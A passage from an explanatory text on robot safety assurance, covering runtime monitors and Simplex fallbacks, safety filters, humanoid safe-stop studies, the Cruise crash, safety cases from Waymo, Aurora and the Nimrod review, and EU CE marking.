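Process evidence is most convincing when the claim about the network rests on a measurement and the process gives a reason to believe that measurement. A miss rate of one in 1,000 means little if the test images might have leaked into the training set, and a record of who held the images and when they used them settles that doubt. A record of data collection can also show that the 3,000 images of crouching workers came from 3,000 different encounters.

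Test sets are far too small for developers to show that the warehouse robot's detector misses fewer than one person in 10 million, as performance level d requires. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent encounters without a miss. An owner with 1,000 robots could collect that many in nine months, but only if something else, such as a laser scanner, protected the people in the aisle while the robots worked.

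## Monitors and fallback controllers that act during operation

Engineers can let a complex, unverified part run a robot as long as a simple, verified part can overrule it in time. The simple part consists of a runtime monitor, which checks the robot while it operates, and a fallback, which is what the robot does when the monitor raises an alarm. For example, a laser scanner can protect people while engineers gather evidence on an unproven detector.

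### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is Simplex. It was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted it to systems with many components. Simplex pairs a complex controller, which does the job as well as it can but without guarantees, with a simple controller that keeps the robot safe, though the job may suffer. A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and switches to the simple one if the command could lead to danger. In the warehouse, the complex controller could be a trained planner, and the simple one a routine that brakes at 2 m/s².

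The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the robot breaks a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable ones, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s and is 0.50 m from a rack, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because it needs 0.56 m to brake. A common rule is to switch when the state could leave the recoverable set within one control step. The robot covers at most 0.30 m in a 0.2-second step, so the module has to switch when the rack is 0.86 m away.

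The module also has to decide when to return control to the planner, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. If it returns control as soon as the state is recoverable again, the robot brakes briefly, the planner speeds it up again, and the robot moves towards the rack in jerks. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger distance for returning control to the planner than for taking it away.

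Recoverable states are easy to calculate for a wheeled robot on a straight line but hard for most other machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace a proof about the simple controller. In each cycle, a program predicts what will happen if the robot carries out the complex controller's next command and then follows the simple controller's fallback plan. If the predicted outcome is safe, the robot carries out the command and stores the plan. If not, it follows the plan it stored in the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. In one case study, this provably prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

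The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a crash of the operating system can disable the simple controller and the decision module too. This is a good reason to run the monitor on separate hardware, such as the warehouse robot's safety controller.

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for such designs, which it calls run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) applied only to unmanned aircraft. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage. The complex function may be off-the-shelf software not developed to aviation standards. According to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269*, the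 run-time assurance system's own components must meet the level of rigour that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The standard therefore moves the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor, the switch and the fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, described the reasoning behind the 2021 revision before it was finished.

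### Deriving the rules from the hazards

Developers often write a monitor's rules case by case, and many monitors can only cut the power permanently. Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to derive rules systematically and to allow temporary interventions. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes the steps. Analysts begin with a HAZOP study, going through the robot's functions with guide words such as "too fast" or "too late" to identify what could go wrong. They turn each hazard into an invariant, a condition that must always hold. A tool then finds the alert states, which the robot must pass through before it can violate the invariant, and looks for interventions that would prevent the violation.

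Suppose the warehouse robot could hit someone with its arm if it drove fast with the arm extended. The invariant is that the arm is never extended while the base moves faster than 0.5 m/s. If braking is the only intervention, the monitor has to brake whenever the speed reaches 0.4 m/s, even with the arm folded. Otherwise the arm might unfold at full speed, and the brakes would take effect too late. That rule is safe, but the robot can never use its top speed, so deliveries take about three times as long.

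SMOF rejects this solution because it also checks permissiveness, meaning that the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. If the designers add a lock for the arm, the tool can find a better pair of rules:

- If the arm is folded and the speed reaches 0.4 m/s, lock the arm.
- If the arm is extended and the speed reaches 0.4 m/s, brake.

The robot can now drive at full speed and extend its arm fully, though not at the same time. The tool searches combinations of alert states and interventions, and uses the model checker NuSMV to confirm that a combination is safe and permissive. LAAS also tried treating the problem as a game between the monitor and an adversary, but dropped this version because it performed poorly.

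The researchers applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot from Kuka, an airport maintenance robot from Sterela and a livestock-feeding robot from Kuhn. They found that the tool often cannot produce a solution because its default permissiveness requirements are too demanding, so engineers can replace them with job-specific ones. The designers of a feeding robot, for example, might accept that it can never reverse at full speed. The result still depends on the analysts having thought of the hazard and on interventions working as the model assumes, so a worn arm lock would invalidate the rule above.

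### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch either accepts the complex controller's command or discards it. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible, and many filters use a control barrier function to calculate the change. This is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. For the warehouse robot heading straight for a fixed obstacle, a suitable function is the distance left over after braking:

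h = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the available braking of 2 m/s². The filter accepts a command only if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

This inequality allows the margin h to shrink, but more and more slowly as h approaches zero. If the inequality always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative. Designers choose α, and a larger value lets the robot get closer before the filter intervenes.

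The distance d shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes with the commanded acceleration a, so dh/dt is −v − v·a/b. Substituting this into the inequality gives a limit on the command:

a ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

Suppose the robot is 1.2 m from a rack and moving at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, α is 2 per second, and the planner commands it to hold that speed.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
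| Margin h | 1.2 − 1.5²/(2 × 2) | 0.64 m |
| Highest acceleration allowed | 2 × (2 × 0.64/1.5 − 1) | −0.3 m/s² |
| Planner's command | Hold the speed | 0 m/s² |
| Command sent to the motors | Closest allowed value to 0 | −0.3 m/s² |

The robot starts to slow gently, whereas a Simplex switch would let it drive on to 0.86 m and then brake hard. For a six-joint arm, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the allowed command closest to the proposed one.

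The calculation assumes that commands take effect immediately. The robot actually takes 0.2 seconds to respond, by which time it will be only 0.9 m from the rack. The margin is then 0.34 m, and the correct command is −1.1 m/s². If the obstacle is a worker, h also has to allow for her walking.

With a single rack, an acceptable command always exists, because full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h is zero or more. With several constraints there may be none, for example when a person is in front of the robot and a forklift is approaching from behind. Filters can also chatter, meaning the command alternates rapidly near the edge of the safe set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex where computing power is limited, but adds that a safe switching rule is also hard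 to derive.

Developers can put the same filter between a robot foundation model and the motors, but the robot may get stuck. If the filter stops the arm short of a worker's shoulder, the model receives nearly the same image as before and may output the same movement repeatedly. Developers therefore need a way to signal to the model that the filter blocked its command, or a rule that makes the robot request help. The filter also can't prevent mistakes in the task itself, such as fetching the wrong solvent.

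### Shields and message monitors

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a component that removes unsafe actions from the program's options, both during training and afterwards. Engineers can derive a shield from a specification by formal synthesis. In the six-state warehouse model, the shield would remove the command to start a job whenever a person is near, and the program could freely explore the remaining actions. The program may learn to rely on the shield, so the robot's good behavior with the shield in place isn't enough reason to remove it after training.

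Other monitors only observe. In runtime verification, a program reads the messages that a robot's components exchange, for example through ROS, and checks them against a temporal-logic formula. Azaiez and colleagues found that publications on this method have increased substantially since 2013. If a robot must stop within 0.95 seconds of a person coming closer than 2.4 m, the monitor starts a timer when the person crosses that distance and reports a violation if the robot is still moving when the time runs out. By then the robot may have hit the person. To prevent the accident, the designers need an earlier check, such as whether the robot has begun to slow down within 0.2 seconds. Some properties are unsuitable for monitoring. For example, a monitor can never observe a violation of "every waiting job eventually starts", because a waiting job might still start later.

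### The argument for certifying only the monitor

If a monitor can overrule the complex controller, it is tempting to verify only the monitor and ignore everything behind it. This requires four premises for each hazard:

1. The monitor detects the hazard.
2. It acts early enough.
3. A safe fallback exists from wherever the robot is.
4. The switch to the fallback does no harm.

The argument is strong for a wheeled robot that might drive into a rack, because a certified scanner measures the distance to the rack, the stopping distance is known, and standing still is usually safe.

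Detection becomes much harder when the hazard depends on what an object is. A driverless car can't brake for every plastic bag on a motorway, so its monitor has to tell bags from people, which requires learned perception. The monitor is then no longer simple and, like the system it monitors, includes a neural network that engineers can't verify.

A learned monitor can still help if it fails independently of the planner. Suppose the planner heads for a person in one encounter in 1,000, the monitor misses one person in 1,000, and the robot meets ten people an hour. If the errors are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters, or 10⁻⁵ times per hour. But if the planner and the monitor share a camera and a network, the planner will mostly head for people because the network has missed them, and the monitor will miss them too. The rate is then close to 10⁻² per hour, about the same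 as with no monitor.

Timing also rules out some interventions. A part that slips from the gripper a metre above the floor lands 0.45 seconds later, and stopping the robot doesn't prevent the fall. A useful monitor would have to detect the weak grip before the arm lifts the part.

### Whether a humanoid can still stop

A safe fallback is hardest to guarantee for a robot that must balance to stand still. Two teams have tried to predict whether a stop would succeed, both using the Unitree G1.

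Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to monitor a robot and detect "unstoppable" states, from which it could not stop safely. The robot's task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it and put it down. The researchers recorded states from the task, triggered a stop from each one in a simulator, and noted whether the robot reached a standing pose without falling or hitting anything. Most states are easy to stop from, so they took extra samples where the monitor made mistakes. With 7,300 states from 54 runs, the monitor detected 88% of the unstoppable states in simulation. Sampling the runs evenly gave 89% but used 12,600 states.

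The monitor can trigger a stop before the robot enters an unstoppable state, so the team had to choose how cautious to make it.

| Setting and test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious, simulation | 99.4% | 62% |
| Middle, simulation | 94% | 94% |
| Least cautious, simulation | 82% | 99% |
| States from five runs of the real robot | 94% | 70% |

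On the real robot's data, the monitor would have raised an alarm in three out of ten states from which the robot could have stopped safely. It was also less reliable on floors with unusually high friction, where it detected 75% of the states from which the robot could not stop safely, compared with 89% in the default simulation. On such floors the robot's feet can't slide a little as it brakes, so it tips over.

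Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. This is unconvincing because a 1% failure rate per demand fits SIL 2 only for safety functions that operate less than once a year, and a monitor that runs continuously needs fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If someone needs the robot to stop once every 100 hours while it is in an unstoppable state, and the monitor misses 0.6% of those states, there are 6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about 60 times the limit. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, which shares three authors with the paper, more cautiously describes the monitor's output as a probabilistic confidence and not a certifiable guarantee.

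Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping behaviour and two networks that estimate whether it will work. The robot attempts a stop only if both networks have predicted success in each of the last five control steps (0.1 seconds in total). Otherwise it lets its joints go soft and falls. In simulation, the stop succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from poses unlike those in training. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined at higher speeds.

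The rate at which the networks approve stops that then fail matters more for safety. Under conditions like those in training, they approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed, or 3.9%, and rejected about 10% of those that would have succeeded. On the unfamiliar poses, where a robot most needs the estimates, they were at their worst, and the networks approved 18.5% of the failing stops even when both had to agree. On a real G1, the stop failed in 3 of 30 attempts during the easiest of five test movements and in 28 of 30 during the hardest. These counts are uncertain because the team didn't record the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the networks' output.

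Both studies also show that the fallback is not always safe. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, most failures happened when the robot's upper body hit something as it moved into the standing pose with its feet still. Long and colleagues point out that an immediate stop can fail in some states where letting the complex controller continue the movement would have made the robot stoppable again. A fallback that makes the robot fall softly also protects the robot more than it protects a person standing beside it.

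### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

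| Seconds after the taxi hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
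| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the taxi begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The taxi's fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the goal of such a fallback a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum. According to Cruise, Exponent found that the taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, and an error in its map contributed to the manoeuvre. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the taxi carried out the fallback as designed in a situation where it was dangerous.

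A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The check on wheel slip, which doesn't involve recognising people, ended the dragging. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. This supports the case for simple monitors, although a better one would have kept the taxi still after any collision.

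Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and not move until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly. That criticism was reasonable, since a stationary car can obstruct a fire engine. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds to a collision. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as the car trying to pull over when it should have stayed still.

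Staying still can also be dangerous. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing needs to move, and if the warehouse robot has pinned someone's leg against a rack, staff need a way to release the brakes by hand and push the robot back. The designers have to examine the fallback for hazards as carefully as normal operation, including its effect on someone the robot has already hit.

### Needless stops

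A needless stop in a warehouse rarely injures anyone, but it delays work. If each of 1,000 robots makes one false stop an hour and a worker needs two minutes to check the aisle and reset the robot, the owner needs 33 people who do nothing else. The owner will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, let the robots restart by themselves or switch the monitor off. Designers can also weaken a safeguard to avoid false alarms, as Uber's did when they delayed emergency braking in the Tempe car.

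A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore affects safety as well as productivity. At the most cautious setting in Sun and colleagues' simulations, the monitor would stop the robot in 38% of safe states, and few factories would leave it switched on. Graded responses reduce unnecessary stops. The warehouse robot can slow down when a person is 4 m away and stop only if she keeps approaching, and a safety filter does something similar automatically. Owners can also record every intervention and check whether it was necessary. If the number of justified stops rises after a software update, the new planner is relying on the monitor more often, which gives the monitor more chances to fail.

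## Safety cases: arguing that the evidence is enough

By this stage, the warehouse robot's developers might have a calculated failure rate for the protective stop, a proof about stopping distances, brake test results, miss rates for a person detector and a log of the monitor's interventions. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the robot into the aisle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls safety cases the most widely used approach for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning.

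A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion that people are safe, so that a critic can challenge each step. This reasoning is needed because a checklist, a test report and a certificate can all be accurate while the robot is unsafe in this particular aisle. The checklist records that the robot has a scanner, the test report shows that it stopped within 0.86 m in 50 trials, and the certificate states that an outside body found its stop chain to meet performance level e.

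### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it reaches anyone". Developers break each claim into smaller ones until they can support the smallest with evidence, and the argument explains why the smaller claims establish the larger one. The context specifies which aisle, robot and software version the claim covers. Assumptions are conditions the developers accept without proof, for example that nobody runs.

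Many developers draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles contain evidence. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal is divided into smaller goals, such as "argue over each hazard in turn". Rounded boxes contain context, and ovals contain assumptions. A small diamond under a goal means that its support is incomplete.

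Suppose the top claim for the warehouse robot is that it is acceptably safe when it brings parts to workers in this aisle, on a dry floor, at up to 1.5 m/s. The next two levels might look like this:

| Claim | Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The moving robot does not hit anyone | The scanner detects anyone within the protective distance | 500 trials with test cylinders on an open floor, none missed |
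| | The safety controller then always commands a stop | Model checking and code review |
| | The robot stops within 0.86 m | Monthly brake tests |
| | The stop chain fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours | Failure-rate calculation |
| The arm and its load do not injure anyone | Contact forces stay within the limits | Force measurements |
| | The gripper does not drop parts | 2,000 lifts without a drop |

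The evidence that the gripper is reliable is limited. Its 2,000 lifts without a drop show, with 95% confidence, only that it drops fewer than one part in about 670. At 200 lifts a day, it could drop a part every three or four days.

The claim about the scanner is weaker still, although its evidence looks respectable. The trials took place on an open floor, but the robot's route passes the blind corner, where the scanner can't detect a person until they are 0.5 m away. If the robot passes the corner 100 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone is standing just behind it on one pass in 1,000, the robot hits somebody about once every ten shifts. That is 125,000 times the failure rate claimed for the stop chain. The weakest part of the case is therefore the assumption that the open-floor results apply to the aisle, for which it contains no evidence. Better brakes or relays would hardly help,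 but the developers could mount a second scanner on the wall or make the robot slow to 0.17 m/s before the corner. At that speed the separation formula requires only 0.5 m, before margins.

### UL 4600 and indicators from the field

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. The safety case must address the product's whole life, including design, data, testing, maintenance, updates and retirement. Developers can reuse evidence gathered for ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults, and for ISO 21448.

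UL 4600 contains criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe its form. It also sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore conform to the standard with very different targets, and an assessor would have to judge whether each company had justified its targets.

The standard also links the safety case to operation after release through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim. For the claim about the scanner, the owner might count how often the robot first detects a person at less than 2.4 m, with a threshold of one encounter in 100,000. A fleet with 40 million encounters a year could have up to 400 late detections. If it had 4,000, the claim would be false even if nobody had been hurt, and the developers would have to correct the robot or the argument. Accident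 counts would reveal the same problem much later. However, an indicator can only test a claim that somebody wrote down, and the robot needs some way to recognise a late detection.

The third edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, defines these indicators more precisely, according to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*. The edition also added requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident, about half a year before the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

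### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York developed two methods for building such cases. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cover a single learned component. Applied to the warehouse robot's person detector, the six stages are roughly these:

1. Scoping: the developers describe the detector's role and the safety requirements that the robot's designers have assigned to it.
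2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable targets, such as a maximum miss rate for people lying down.
3. Data: they specify, collect and check the images for training and testing.
4. Learning: they train the network and record why they chose this model over others.
5. Verification: they test it against the targets with images that played no part in training.
6. Deployment: they install it on the robot and check that it still meets the targets with the real camera and computer.

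Each stage produces evidence and comes with a template argument in GSN. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to pedestrian detection in an emergency-braking system. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence for one component.

AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements from the designers of the wider system, so it can't correct a requirement that is wrong. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which the York researchers published in 2022, covers the wider system in eight stages. Developers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and define how the robot should behave to stay safe in them. They then derive safety requirements, show that the design satisfies them, and analyse failures that could make the robot dangerous. The last two stages deal with operation outside the intended context and with verification. The blind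 corner should be among the hazardous scenarios, and the rule to slow down would be part of the safe behaviour. A burst pipe that wets the floor takes the robot out of its context, so the developers need a plan for detecting the water and stopping.

### What Waymo and Aurora have published

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that its driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into those that come from the vehicle's architecture (such as a blind spot between sensors), from its driving behaviour, and from running the service. Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of GSN. To counter one-sidedness, the tables have a column for limitations and another for alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

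Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before it deploys a new release. Six of them are these:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that others cause, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
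| Predicted collisions | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" and resolved it on time |
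| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service, and whether to suspend operations |

The other six criteria cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, traffic rules, scenarios that could cause severe injuries, and software bugs. Waymo does not combine the results into one figure, because Favarò and colleagues consider that unachievable at present. A steering committee of senior staff weighs the results and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit a release to certain places or a maximum mileage. No criterion takes precedence over the others, but single events have blocked a deployment.

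The team that writes Waymo's safety case is separate from the people whose methods it describes, and another reviewer checks the case for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. Waymo (2025) reports that an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, read its policies, interviewed staff, and confirmed that its safety case programme follows industry guidance and the standard ISO 15026-2. That audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, not whether the cars are safe enough.

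The two papers leave out the full set of claims, the internal evidence and the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on the measures before anyone sets minimum values. Meanwhile, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo requires 10% or 80% fewer collisions than human drivers. Its crash record provides some of the missing evidence, but only for software that has already driven millions of miles. Carmakers also disclose little. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the method behind BMW's system for motorway traffic jams, but warns that the numbers in its examples are not fully realistic.

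Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, claims that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) groups the supporting claims under five principles. The vehicle should drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously and withstand threats, and the company should be trustworthy. Aurora selects the claims relevant to each use, about 200 with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 without one (Aurora, 2022). A board of its own senior leaders approves or rejects each safety case.

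Aurora reported in October 2024 that it had closed 97% of the safety case for its first driverless route, and promised not to launch until it had closed the rest. If the case had 500 claims, 15 would still be open. The percentage measures progress on paperwork rather than safety, because an open claim about the brakes matters far more than one about public reporting.

In 2026 the consultancy Edge Case spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case. It reviewed the whole structure and a sample of claims that it chose itself, and concluded that the case was well structured and actively maintained. A sample can miss every faulty claim. If 10 of 500 claims were faulty, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a one in three chance of missing all 10. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case states that he has no influence on its reports. The audit is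 still better evidence than an internal review, but a regulator would have good reason to want an assessor with no such connection.

### The Nimrod case

The standard objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. If a manager asks an engineer to show that a robot is safe, the engineer will naturally collect the tests it passed.

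On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), who led the official review, recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

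The Nimrod Review (2009) called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

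Three years without an injury is also weak evidence that a warehouse robot is safe. If the robot works 4,000 hours a year, 12,000 hours without a dangerous failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate of such failures is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high even for performance level a.

The Nimrod team did the job badly, as defenders of safety cases point out, but any method has to work for people who are busy and already convinced that the system is safe. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, so appointing one isn't enough. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but find the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Haddon-Cave himself recommended shorter "risk cases" rather than abolishing safety cases.

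### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

One remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a report that the robot failed to detect someone in the aisle. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if correct, doesn't support the claim. One example is that the trials took place on an open floor. Noticing this would have exposed the problem with the blind corner before anyone got hurt.

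Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes the search for defeaters part of the method. Safety case authors record every defeater and their response to it, and may write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out the possible responses. The developers can refute the defeater, for instance by showing that the robot's route avoids the corner. They can mitigate it by making the robot slow down there. Or they can accept what remains as a residual doubt, such as the chance that someone runs round the corner, and whoever approves the robot then has to accept it too.

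Assurance 2.0 also recommends deductive steps, in which the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. The warehouse case fails this test because the robot might block a fire exit, even if it never hits anyone and the arm never injures anyone. To make the step deductive, the developers would have to add a claim that they have found all the serious hazards. Nobody can prove that claim, but stating it lets a reviewer ask who did the hazard analysis and whether they talked to anyone who works in the aisle.

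### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose a safety case depends on 500 claims and its authors are 99.9% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 500 are true is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 99.9%, depending on how they are related. The authors rarely have a basis for the 99.9% figure. Also, some false claims, such as one about record-keeping, may not endanger anyone.

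*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative that counts defeaters. A team that has found ten and resolved nine writes 9|10. This records progress, but it rewards teams that don't look very hard. A team that finds two trivial defeaters and resolves both scores 2|2, while a team that finds 40 and leaves one open scores 39|40, although the second team probably knows its robot much better. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can capture confidence. That seems right, but without one the decision depends on judgement, and two competent assessors may disagree about the same case.

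### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Sujan et al. (2016) note that several hazardous industries accept them as a way to demonstrate that risk is managed, but also cite studies that found a lack of evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases as a regulatory tool. Habli and colleagues point out that the same question about effectiveness applies to most safety activities.

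Testing directly whether safety cases reduce accidents would take a very large trial. If a site has one serious accident per century and safety cases halve that rate, a trial with the usual statistical power would need about 4,700 site-years in each group. Researchers could more easily plant known flaws in safety cases and measure how many the reviewers find. This would test the review rather than the effect on accidents, but the review needs testing too. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) observes that developers have put considerable effort into constructing safety cases, while systematic methods for evaluating them remain underdeveloped.

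### Cases drafted or reviewed by language models

Language models could reduce the effort both jobs take. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most research so far has used them to draft cases, usually in GSN with OpenAI's GPT models, or to suggest defeaters. The paper itself studies how to automate the review of cases, which it found no earlier system had done. It also cites a critical review by Graydon and Lehman (2025) of whether language models can do such work at all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) deals with characterising and managing defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) deals with automatically checking the quality of those that language models suggest.

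Suggesting defeaters is probably the safest use of a language model, provided that engineers keep looking for defeaters themselves. A poor suggestion wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, and a good one may reveal a flaw. Drafting is riskier, because a fluent document can look finished when nobody has thought about the hazards. The Nimrod team spent nearly four years on a safety case that was only a paperwork exercise, and a language model could produce a similar document in an afternoon. If the same model then reviews its draft, it may overlook the same gaps, much as two copies of one network tend to fail to detect the same people.

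A model that receives only the documents also cannot discover facts they omit. The warehouse table doesn't mention a blind corner that an engineer walking the robot's route would find in a few minutes.

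## Approval of industrial, service and humanoid robots

Even if a company's board accepts the safety case for its warehouse robot, the company needs the legal right to sell the robot. In the European Union, makers of most robots can assess their own product, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark without outside approval. Public authorities check some products afterwards. An outside body must examine a machine only if it falls into one of a few listed categories, which include some learned safety systems but not industrial robots or humanoids.

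### The route to a CE mark

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation contains essential health and safety requirements, which are legal obligations worded as aims. For example, a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the stop control must have priority over the start controls. These requirements don't specify a separation distance or a performance level.

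Designers find such figures in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards remain voluntary, but a maker who uses another method does not benefit from this presumption of conformity and has to show that the machine satisfies the law.

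The maker of the warehouse robot would go through these steps:

1. Assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse such as a worker riding on the base.
2. Design the robot to meet the essential requirements, using harmonised standards where they exist.
3. Compile the technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years.
4. Carry out the conformity assessment, which for most robots is internal production control, without an outside body.
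5. Sign the EU declaration of conformity, which makes the maker responsible for compliance, and attach the CE mark.

The CE mark is usually the maker's own statement, although a buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters CE.

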